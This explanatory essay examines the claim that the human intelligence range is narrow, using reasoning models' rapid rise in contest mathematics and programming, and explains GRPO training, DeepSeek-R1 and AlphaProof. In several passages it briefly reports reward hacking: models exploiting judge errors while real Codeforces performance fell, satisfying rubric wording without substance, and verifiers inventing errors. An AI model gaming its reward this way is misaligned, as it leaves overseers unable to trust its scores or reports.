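# Reasoning models in contest mathematics and programming, and the claim that the human range of intelligence is narrow

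## The claim that the human range is narrow, and the contests that test it

The narrow-range claim, an argument about artificial intelligence (AI) that dates from the 2000s, holds that the least and most able humans lie close together on the scale of possible intelligence. On this view, the difference between a dull person and a genius is small compared with the difference between either of them and a chimpanzee, though it looks large in daily life. People who accept the claim have often predicted from it that once AI reaches the level of a weak human thinker, it will very soon pass the strongest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who did most to spread the idea, conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance between weak and strong human thinkers.

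Contests in mathematics and programming are a good test of the forecast because their organisers publish scores for many people, including some of the best in the world. Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems rose from the middle of those rankings to above the top human contestants. Supporters of the claim have meant at least three different things by it, and how much this rise tells us depends on which one they meant.

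### The 2008 chart and the reasons behind it

Yudkowsky set out the claim in his 2008 blog post *My Childhood Role Model*, which describes a chart from his lectures. He wrote that in everyday life, the scale of intelligence seems to run from "village idiot" to Einstein. His chart shows a longer scale, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all towards the left end. The two humans are almost touching, and the chimpanzee is well to their left. The scale continues to the right, where he imagined things like a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet.

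The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap. He had read about planet-sized minds in science fiction at twelve, and he admitted in the same post that arguing from fiction is a fallacy.

The serious argument in the post is anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them make only minor adjustments to the same basic design. Yudkowsky gave a fuller version in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Suppose a piece of mental machinery requires ten genes, each carried by half the population. The chance that one person inherits all ten is one half to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. Natural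 selection can do little to favor machinery that is so rarely complete. Complex machinery therefore has to spread one piece at a time until everyone has it, and people without brain damage or a specific genetic defect all have the same parts.

Yudkowsky also argued that the human and chimpanzee lines split only about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built major new brain architecture, and that human brains look mostly like chimpanzee brains with some areas enlarged. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report, he made a related argument from the fossil record. If each further gain in intelligence were exponentially harder to achieve than the last, evolution should have taken ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not.

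These arguments make a decent case that human brains share one design. They do much less to show that minds of similar design have similar abilities, and the chimpanzee rather counts against it. On Yudkowsky's own account chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, and they do no science whatever, so a small change in design can evidently make an enormous difference to performance. (Mice have a hippocampus and a cerebellum too.)

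Hanson objected on different grounds in the same debate. He thought a mind's power comes mostly from its content, meaning the facts, routines and strategies it has accumulated, much as New York's wealth comes from the millions of specific things people do there and very little from its street plan. If that is right, two people with the same brain design can differ greatly in ability simply because one of them has spent twenty years learning.

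### Three claims in one picture

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, brought the comparison to a much larger audience and used it to make three different points. The first was about how much room lies above us. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as Miles Brundage noted in his review *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom followed Yudkowsky in suggesting that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. The second was about design. In a sentence reproduced on the website organism.earth, Bostrom claimed that, seen less parochially, a dumb person and a clever one "have nearly indistinguishable minds". The third was a forecast about speed. In his 2015 TED talk, which Haas (2015) quotes in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom described AI taking many years of hard work to reach the level of a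 mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", he said, naming a celebrated physicist.

So the chart can stand for any of these:

- (a) Room above: much more intelligence is possible than the best humans have.
- (b) Similar design: as pieces of machinery, weak and strong human minds differ very little.
- (c) Fast crossing: AI will get from the level of a weak human mind to that of a strong one in a short time.

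None of these claims entails another. If there is much room above humans, the human range is a small part of the whole, but AI could still take decades to cross it. Contest results bear least on the claim that this room exists. Someone who doubts it needs a different kind of argument, such as the one Brundage quotes from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, that exponentially growing complexity may impose a hard limit on any intelligence, human or machine.

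Similar design comes closer to implying a fast crossing of the human range, and I suspect most readers of the chart moved from one idea to the other without noticing.

The step also assumes that the work AI developers must do is proportional to the difference between one human brain and another. That might be true if developers were building something like a brain and adjusting it. If AI gets its abilities some other way, the similarity of human brains is weak evidence of how much work developers must do.

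Even if human minds were not similar in design, an AI system could cross a wide human range quickly, given enough money and computing power or the ability to improve itself. A quick climb through the contest rankings is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that human minds are similar. A slow climb would not change how much room there is above human ability.

The 2008 post gives no timescale for "fast". In December of that year, in the written part of his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky defined it as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He was describing "FOOM", his term for the leap of a self-improving AI to a level far beyond anything else around. Within days he had loosened this claim, allowing for some number of years of ordinary work before the AI reached the critical point and writing that a leap lasting two years would still support his argument.

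Strictly, then, "weeks or hours" is not an estimate of how long an AI would take to get from village idiot to Einstein. But Yudkowsky expected the leap to begin when an AI slightly exceeds humans, or probably well before, and a leap that begins below the human range has to pass through it. *Foom & Doom 1*, a retrospective essay, describes the typical scenario of that period similarly, with a system going from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months.

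### Early evidence that the range is wide

The best-known reply is *The range of human intelligence*, a page associated with the researcher Katja Grace and published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress. It looked at people's performance rather than their brains, and argued that on most tasks people range from complete incapacity to world champion. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one sitting of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and the top score was 100. Both examples include only people good enough to be in the laboratory or the competition. Computers had also taken decades to cross the human range in chess and Go.

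Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A zero on the Putnam reflects the difficulty of the paper as well as the ability of the student, and easier questions would have given nearly everyone some points and shrunk the ratio. The spread can be modest for abilities that have a natural unit of measurement. In the 1930s David Wechsler, who designed widely used intelligence tests, compared roughly the best and worst in a thousand people and often found a ratio of only two or three to one. AI Impacts also conceded that the large gaps might come more from learning, or from a mixture of separate skills, than from general intelligence.

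Its more interesting argument is that harmful mutations could explain why people with similar brains differ so much in ability. Each generation acquires new mutations, and natural selection removes the harmful ones only gradually, so every population carries some. If some of them impair thinking, people who share the same brain design will differ in ability because they carry different mutations. This weakens the inference that AI will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar in design. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. The page's extreme example is a brain-dead person, whose brain may have much the same architecture as a living person's. Having built the first brain would not mean an engineer was close to building the second.

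Scott Alexander tried to reconcile the two sides in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and took it to mean that an AI might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Grace's data was evidence against this. Alexander thought the mutation argument didn't resolve the main puzzle, because the distance from a mouse to an average person still seemed immeasurably greater than the distance from an average person to Einstein.

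He suggested that the brain may be specialised hardware that most people cannot redirect to chess. He compared it to an expensive gaming computer locked so that it runs only *Minecraft*, whose owner has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. A bad chess player is using the blocks, while a master has found a way to use some of the computer's real hardware. Driving is a problem for this explanation, because recognising objects and steering around them are what brains evolved to do, yet self-driving cars in 2017 seemed stuck somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

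Or perhaps computers are far better than humans at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their average falls in between. Alexander thought something like this was true, but found it odd that the average fell within the human range so often.

That left him with the possibility that the human range really is enormous. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee could then need up to fifty more to pass Einstein, even at a steady pace. As a very rough check, he looked at brain volume. In one sample of 46 men it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread not hugely smaller than the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. He thought this explanation fit the data best, though he plainly found it hard to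 believe. It is also uncomfortable, because if evolution produced so vast a range in so little time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Even if AI took a long time to cross the human range in the past, it might not in future.

Alexander's second thought, about uneven sub-abilities, raises a doubt about the chart itself. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, criticises the "linear model", which places all minds on one line from less to more intelligent. It argues that an AI system can do brilliantly on one kind of test without that warranting any assumption about its abilities elsewhere. Progress is easier to measure one task at a time. The human range on a task is the span from a weak human performer to the best one, and the crossing time is how much calendar time AI takes to cross that span. Both depend heavily on which humans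 one counts.

### The models

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. A base model has been trained only to make these predictions. When given an olympiad problem, it produces a likely continuation, which may be a solution, a confident wrong answer or another olympiad problem.

A reasoning model starts as a base model and is trained further with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever tended to earn a reward. The resulting model writes at length before it answers. In this intermediate text, called its chain of thought, it may try small cases, identify a contradiction, abandon an approach and start again. The text works rather like scratch paper, because the model uses everything already written to predict what comes next.

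A verifiable reward is one that a computer can calculate by an automatic check. If the correct answer to a problem is 204, a short program can compare the model's answer with 204. If the problem asks for code, another program can run the code on test inputs. No person needs to read the attempts, so it is practical to score millions of them. A checkable domain is a field where correct results can be recognised easily and reliably. Contest mathematics and programming are close to ideal examples, with the large exception of proofs written in ordinary prose, which have no answer key.

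### The contests

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) falls on the easy side of that exception. Entrants are mostly high-school students who did well in an earlier multiple-choice round. They have three hours for 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Only the final answer counts, so a correct number reached by bad reasoning gets full credit. This format makes AIME very convenient for testing AI, but the exam can't distinguish between models that get all 15 problems right.

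The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires proofs. Each country sends up to six students, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. They get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Graders award up to 7 points per problem, for a maximum of 42, and a solution with a real gap can lose most of its points. About half of the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2 to 3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The organisers set the cut-offs after marking, so the score needed for gold varies. It was 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

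A student who scores zero at the IMO is among the strongest young mathematicians in their country, but most adults would also score zero. The bottom of the IMO scale is therefore far above the bottom of the human range in mathematics, and an AI whose score rises from zero to gold-medal level has crossed only the upper part of that range. The same caution applies to elite programming contests.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the equivalent contest for school-level programming, with up to four students per country. Contestants get three tasks on each of two five-hour days, and each task is worth 100 points, for a total of 600. Each task is divided into subtasks, so a simple program that handles only short lists might earn 15 points, while full marks require a method fast enough for lists of a million items. To earn a subtask's points, a program normally has to pass every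 test within fixed time and memory limits. Contestants can submit repeatedly, up to a limit, and keep their best result on each subtask. The IOI divides medals in the same way as the IMO.

In the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share a single computer for five hours and work on about a dozen problems. Only complete solutions count. Teams rank by the number of problems solved and then by time, with a 20-minute penalty for each rejected attempt at a problem they go on to solve. The top four teams usually receive gold medals.

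AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites about a dozen of the world's best competitors, who need not be students, to each division of its World Tour Finals. The algorithm division sets problems with exact solutions. In the heuristic division, contestants spend many hours (ten in the 2025 final) on one optimisation problem, such as planning efficient routes, for which nobody expects to find the perfect answer. Programs are scored on the quality of their answers, so even the top score leaves room for improvement.

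Codeforces, a website that holds frequent online contests, covers far more of the range. It gives each participant a rating similar to a chess player's Elo rating, which rises or falls according to whom they beat. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the model behind the ratings puts the chance that A finishes ahead of B at

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A contestant with a 200-point lead in rating has about a 76% chance of beating the lower-rated contestant, and one with a 400-point lead has about a 91% chance. The grandmaster title begins at 2400, and the best humans have reached about 4000.

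Reports on AI often convert these ratings into percentiles, which can mislead. The percentiles compare a model only with people who choose to enter programming contests, and the median Codeforces user is a much better programmer than the median person. Percentiles also compress differences at the top. A new grandmaster is already at around the 99th percentile, so the roughly 1,600 rating points between a new grandmaster and the best human span only about one percentile point.

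## How reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains a reasoning model

A base model trained on many worked solutions can already solve some contest problems some of the time. Reinforcement learning starts from those successes and makes them more frequent by repeating a short procedure thousands of times. The procedure's arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

### One step of training

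The model writes several solutions, say eight, to a problem whose answer is known to be 204. The solutions differ because a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A program checks each final answer, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. Tokens in the correct solutions become a little more likely in the same context, and tokens in the wrong ones a little less likely. The process then repeats with other problems.

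Training checks only the final answer, so when a solution is correct, the update strengthens any false starts and lucky guesses in it along with the good steps. But a habit such as trying small cases first appears more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, so over thousands of problems it is strengthened overall, while an irrelevant turn of phrase is strengthened and weakened about equally.

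The mathematics behind the update is the policy gradient. ("Policy" is the field's word for whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model.) Write π(o | q) for the probability that the model produces output o when given question q, and r(o) for that output's reward. The aim is to increase the average reward,

J = Σ π(o | q) r(o),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. There are far too many outputs for anyone to compute this directly. But the gradient of log π equals the gradient of π divided by π, so the gradient of J, meaning the change in the parameters that raises J fastest, is

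∇J = Σ π(o | q) r(o) ∇ log π(o | q).

This is again an average over outputs that the model would write, so it can be estimated from a sample of them. For each sampled output, the procedure works out which parameter changes would make that output more likely, multiplies them by the reward, and adds up the results. Since π(o | q) is a product of token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, and the change for a whole solution is the sum of the changes for each of its tokens. The training procedure needs only the number that the checker returns, so the checker can be an answer key or a compiler.

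Subtracting the same constant, called the baseline, from every reward can make the gradient estimate much less noisy. It leaves the average gradient unchanged because probabilities sum to 1, so some outputs can only become more likely if others become less likely. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better or worse an attempt went than expected.

### GRPO

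Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which was already widely used for language models, trains a second network to predict the reward from the text so far and uses that prediction as the baseline. The second network is usually about as big as the model itself. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pointed out in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its first reasoning models, that this prediction is also very hard in long reasoning. A partial solution is a poor guide to the final reward because the model may later contradict what it wrote at the start.

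An earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), had introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of G attempts at the same problem and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of r_1, …, r_G) / (standard deviation of r_1, …, r_G).

GRPO's main benefit is that it uses fewer computing resources than PPO. When DeepSeek compared the two on competition problems, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with many more attempts per problem than the older methods, since it judges each attempt only against the others.

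GRPO then adjusts the model to increase the average, over all tokens in all attempts, of

min( ρ A_i , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D.

Here ρ is the probability the model now gives a token, divided by the probability it gave when it generated the attempt. Generating attempts is slow, so developers update the model several times from each batch, and these updates change the probabilities. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and divided them into 16 portions, one per update, so 15 updates had slightly changed the model before it was trained on the last portion.

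The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 0.10. Once its probability reaches 0.12, the formula gives no further credit for raising it until the next batch. If the attempt was wrong, the formula gives no further credit for lowering the probability once it reaches 0.08. This limits how much a few attempts can change the model. DeepSeek used a very loose limit to train R1, setting ε to 10. It found that a low value cut off the learning signal from many tokens, though a high one could make training unstable.

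The last term, β D, penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. For each token, D is x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. D is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The strength β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* but 0.001 for R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first reasoning model. DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it could eventually move from its starting point.

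### A worked example: two correct attempts out of eight

Suppose two of the eight attempts give 204. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. The squared deviations average (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

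*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a shortcut for rewards of 0 and 1: a correct attempt's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong attempts to correct ones. Here that is √(6/2), again 1.73. The results for other groups of eight are as follows.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
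| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. That is useful if the model has found a good idea, but training reinforces a lucky guess just as strongly, which is the "spurious advantage" of the paper's title. A guess is unlikely to be right on AIME, where there are a thousand possible answers. But DeepSeek's training data also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. Eight blind guesses at a four-option question would produce two correct answers on average, and with two correct, the advantages would be exactly those of the worked example.

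The top and bottom rows matter most for the method as a whole. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the rewards equal their mean and there is nothing to strengthen or weaken. (The formula then gives zero divided by zero. Programmers often add a tiny constant to the denominator, as in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), so that the advantages come out as zero.) *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups silent. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a silent group is

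p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, about 10% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, so the model learns nothing from them. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, about 98% of groups contain no correct answer, even with sixteen attempts per group, the number DeepSeek used. At one success in a million, the model would need some 60,000 groups of sixteen on average to produce one correct answer to learn from.

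The base model must already be capable for this training to work. DeepSeek's early experiments used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. But DeepSeek later applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. A base model's knowledge of mathematics therefore probably matters as much as its size.

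It is also why the problems need a range of difficulty. On a standard set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, R1-Zero soon got 90% to 95% of the easier ones right and stayed there, so it would have had little left to learn from problems like these. On level 5 it rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole training run. Success on moderately hard problems can strengthen habits that first give the model a chance of solving harder ones, but only if the training set contains problems at each level of difficulty.

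*DAPO* (2025) discards silent groups, in which every attempt gets the same result, and samples more problems until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. This avoids wasted updates, but the model still can't learn from a problem it never solves. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems with no correct attempt and performance. This is less informative than it sounds, because a weaker model will naturally fail more problems completely.

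### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek published its account in January 2025, and a version later appeared in *Nature*. The purer experiment, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek used a fixed prompt to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags.

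DeepSeek used two kinds of reward, with equal weight. The accuracy reward came from answer keys and program tests. The format reward was for putting the reasoning inside its tags. DeepSeek decided against using a neural network as a judge because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges' errors in long training runs, a problem researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek also left out mathematical proofs because they are difficult to check.

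R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Over that time, its chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It may have seen the questions, since the exam took place before the base model's data cut-off of July 2024, and DeepSeek conceded that its filter for test questions could not catch paraphrases. But the finished R1 solved 75% of the AIME problems from 2025, which were published after its training, so memory can't explain most of the gain.

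The average response also grew steadily through training, into the thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. The likely explanation is that attempts with more checking and retrying were correct more often, so the updates strengthened the tokens that led to checking and retrying. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

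DeepSeek described this as an "aha moment". But at step 8,200 it had also doubled the maximum length of an attempt, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reported that both scores and response lengths jumped at that point. The higher limit may explain some of what looks like a sudden discovery.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model to imitate a few thousand cleaned-up solutions, most of them adapted from R1-Zero's output. This alone brought it to 59.0% on AIME 2024. A round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and after further imitation and a second round the finished R1 reached 79.8%. The large effect of a few thousand examples is relevant to whether the training creates an ability or draws out an existing one, which a later section discusses.

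The second round also covered general helpfulness, which has no answer key, so DeepSeek did use neural judges there. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the scores the judge gave kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell.

### More training and longer answers

OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It did not publish the algorithm, but OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's AIME score rose smoothly with both the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning and test-time compute, the computation the model uses while answering.

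The two charts show steady progress, but their horizontal axes are logarithmic. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that each equal gain in score therefore requires multiplying the computation again, so the amount needed grows exponentially. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* adds that the training chart probably counts only the reinforcement learning, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 from very incomplete base models. If that is right, the chart leaves out the computation used to create the base model.

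A model can use more test-time compute by reasoning longer or by making many attempts. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised that to 83%. Choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

Repeated attempts help much less when a model hasn't learned to reason at length. DeepSeek tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, and found that voting over 64 attempts raised its AIME 2024 score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. On 366 problems from other contests that year, GPT-4o solved 24.7% using an average of 711 tokens per problem, while R1 solved 61.8% using 8,793. Voting over 16 of GPT-4o's answers used more tokens than R1 did and barely helped. A model can find an error in a long chain of thought and continue from there, but separate attempts can't build on one another. R1 also used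 more tokens on harder problems, from fewer than 7,000 on simple ones to over 18,000 on the hardest.

An AI system's contest score therefore depends partly on how much computation its developers allow it. Human contestants all get the same few hours, so comparing the system's score with theirs requires knowing how much computation it was allowed.

### Rewards for proofs

A proof can't be checked against an answer key, so developers have the model write proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, or they train another model to grade proofs written in ordinary prose.

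AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, writes formal proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code. It applies commands called tactics, each of which changes the goals still to be proved, until none remain. A small trusted program then checks the entire proof. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the reward they used to train the system. Each tactic earns −1, so a proof with fewer steps scores higher. When a goal splits into parts, only the longest branch counts, which encourages the system to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. For example, if one part takes three tactics and the other seven, the score from that point is −7.

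Few contest problems existed in Lean, so the team had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations may have been inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still practice by trying to prove or disprove the mistranslated statements. Like R1, it also needed a capable starting point. Before the reinforcement learning, its network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and then on 300,000 proof steps written by people.

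AlphaProof's neural network suggests tactics and estimates how difficult the rest of the proof will be, while a search program explores many sequences of tactics. AlphaProof doesn't produce a long chain of thought in prose, so it is better described as a relative of the reasoning models than as one of them. DeepSeek had tried a similar search for R1 but abandoned it because ordinary text allows too many continuations and because training a network to judge unfinished reasoning proved very difficult. Lean, by contrast, records exactly what remains to be proved after each step.

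For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training during the test. It generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and practises on those. On past IMO problems other than geometry, it solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, 43.7% with 12 hours, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of this extra training. Multiplying the computation by 360 gained about ten percentage points, and multiplying it by a further thousand gained about fifteen. This is much the same pattern as in o1's charts.

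Prose proofs are harder to mark reliably. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and often accepted proofs with obvious errors. To address this, they first trained a verifier to mark proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier had to describe any problems in a proof and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

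This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing an error. So the team trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score, and made the verifier's reward depend on that check too. The average quality of the verifier's reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, although the checking model itself measured that quality.

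With the verifier in place, a proof-writing model could train against it. This model writes a proof and then an assessment of its own proof, and the reward (provided the format is right) is

0.76 × (the proof's score) + 0.24 × (the quality of the self-assessment).

If the model writes a worthless proof and rates it as perfect, the reward is 0. If it rates the same proof as worthless and describes the errors accurately, the reward is 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns a reward of 1. The model therefore earns the most reward by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finishes.

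As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the team ran many checks on each proof and accepted a low score only if enough of the reported errors were confirmed. This process replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training. There was some outside evidence that it worked. When mathematicians marked the model's best proofs for recent contests, the proofs they judged fully correct had also passed all 64 automatic checks. When a proof fell short, the model had usually identified the real faults itself.

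Other researchers have the marker score each answer on several separate criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the reward is a weighted sum of these scores, as when an olympiad marker gives two points for a key lemma and five for the rest of the argument. Partial credit is useful in GRPO because, if eight attempts all fail but some get further than others, their rewards differ and the model can still learn from them. The survey also notes the danger that the model learns to satisfy the wording of the criteria without doing what they were meant to capture.

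The marker also has to be competent and quick. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project to train a very small model to write proofs, tested several open models as markers, and those from the Qwen3 family could not apply the whole marking scheme reliably. Speed matters because a slow marker can hold up the rest of the training.

### How training had changed by 2026

Most leading companies disclose little about how they train reasoning models, as Epoch AI noted, so what is publicly known about training in 2026 comes mainly from open research. Much of that research still uses GRPO with fixes. *Writing-Zero* (2025) lists four that *DAPO* had introduced within two months of R1's release. One removes groups of answers that all receive the same reward, since they provide no training signal. Another raises the limit on how much a token's probability can increase in one batch. This helps unusual ideas, because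 the lower limit, with ε at 0.2, lets a token with a probability of 0.01 reach only 0.012.

*DAPO* also changed how an attempt's length affects training. *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO averages each attempt's contribution over its tokens, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much per token as one of 1,000. This unintentionally encourages long wrong answers. *DAPO* instead averages over all the tokens in the group, so each token counts equally. The fourth change adjusts the reward for attempts that are too long.

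By 2026 some developers had dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does. That project also trains models to use software tools while working on mathematics, whereas R1 couldn't even use a calculator.

The larger change was in the source of the rewards. DeepSeek had excluded proofs and avoided neural judges for reasoning problems when it trained R1. Ten months later, it was using trained judges to produce proofs at the level of an IMO gold medal. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* combines marks for individual reasoning steps with a check on the final answer. DeepSeek had considered rewarding steps for R1 but rejected the idea because it is hard to tell where a step ends or whether it is right, and the model can easily exploit the judge. The 2026 paper tries to reduce these problems with a written marking scheme for each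 question. Trained judges and step marking both leave more room for error than comparing a numerical answer with the correct one.

### Why mathematics and programming suit the method

R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts in about 198 hours on 512 processors, or seven to eight per second. This was possible only because the answers could be checked so quickly. Running programs takes longer than comparing numbers, so DeepSeek ran the checks while the model was writing further attempts. It did not apply large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to ordinary software engineering, because each check took too long. R1 therefore improved more on contest mathematics than on software engineering, compared with DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model without this training. The score on AIME 2024 doubled from 39.2% to 79.8%, while the score on a standard test of repairing real software rose only from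 42.0% to 49.2%.

Decades of contests had also left a large stock of problems with known answers. DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics questions, from regional contests up to international olympiads, and 17,000 programming problems. Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish the test cases they use to check programs, so for more than 7,600 problems from contest sites, DeepSeek had a model generate new test cases, then kept those that distinguished known correct programs from known incorrect ones.

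Each attempt is also short, at a few thousand tokens. A reward at the end is a crude signal of which tokens helped, but averaging over many attempts makes it usable. For a project that lasts months, a single reward at the end would have to cover thousands of decisions, and there would be few other attempts to compare the project with.

The attempts also don't depend on anything happening in the outside world. If each one took a day in a laboratory, 5.3 million attempts would keep a thousand laboratories busy for more than 14 years. Work with no clear check raises further difficulties, which come up later in the discussion of progress beyond contests.

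Training does not directly depend on how clever a person must be to solve a problem. If the model solves each of two problems a quarter of the time, it learns equally readily from both, even if most human contestants solve one and nearly all fail the other. The update itself therefore gives no reason to expect progress to slow near the top of the human range. Training material may become scarce there, since an answer key normally requires someone to have solved the problem first, although Lean can check a proof that nobody has written before.

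## The record in olympiad mathematics, 2024 to 2026

In mid-2024, OpenAI's best general-purpose model, GPT-4o, averaged 12% on AIME 2024 by the company's figures. That is fewer than two of the 15 problems, while a typical entrant solves about five. The reasoning model o1 followed in September and solved about 11 with a single attempt at each. OpenAI estimated that o1's best score, chosen from 1,000 attempts per problem, would place it among the top 500 students in the United States.

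Scores on that exam may be somewhat inflated, because *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on contest problems soon after their release, found signs that models had trained on AIME 2024 questions. But scores on newer exams have also risen. In LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.7 on AIME 2026*, Anthropic's model scored 90% but ranked sixth of 13. Most leading models now score so close to full marks that the exam barely separates them.

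### Silver level in 2024, with translated problems and extra time

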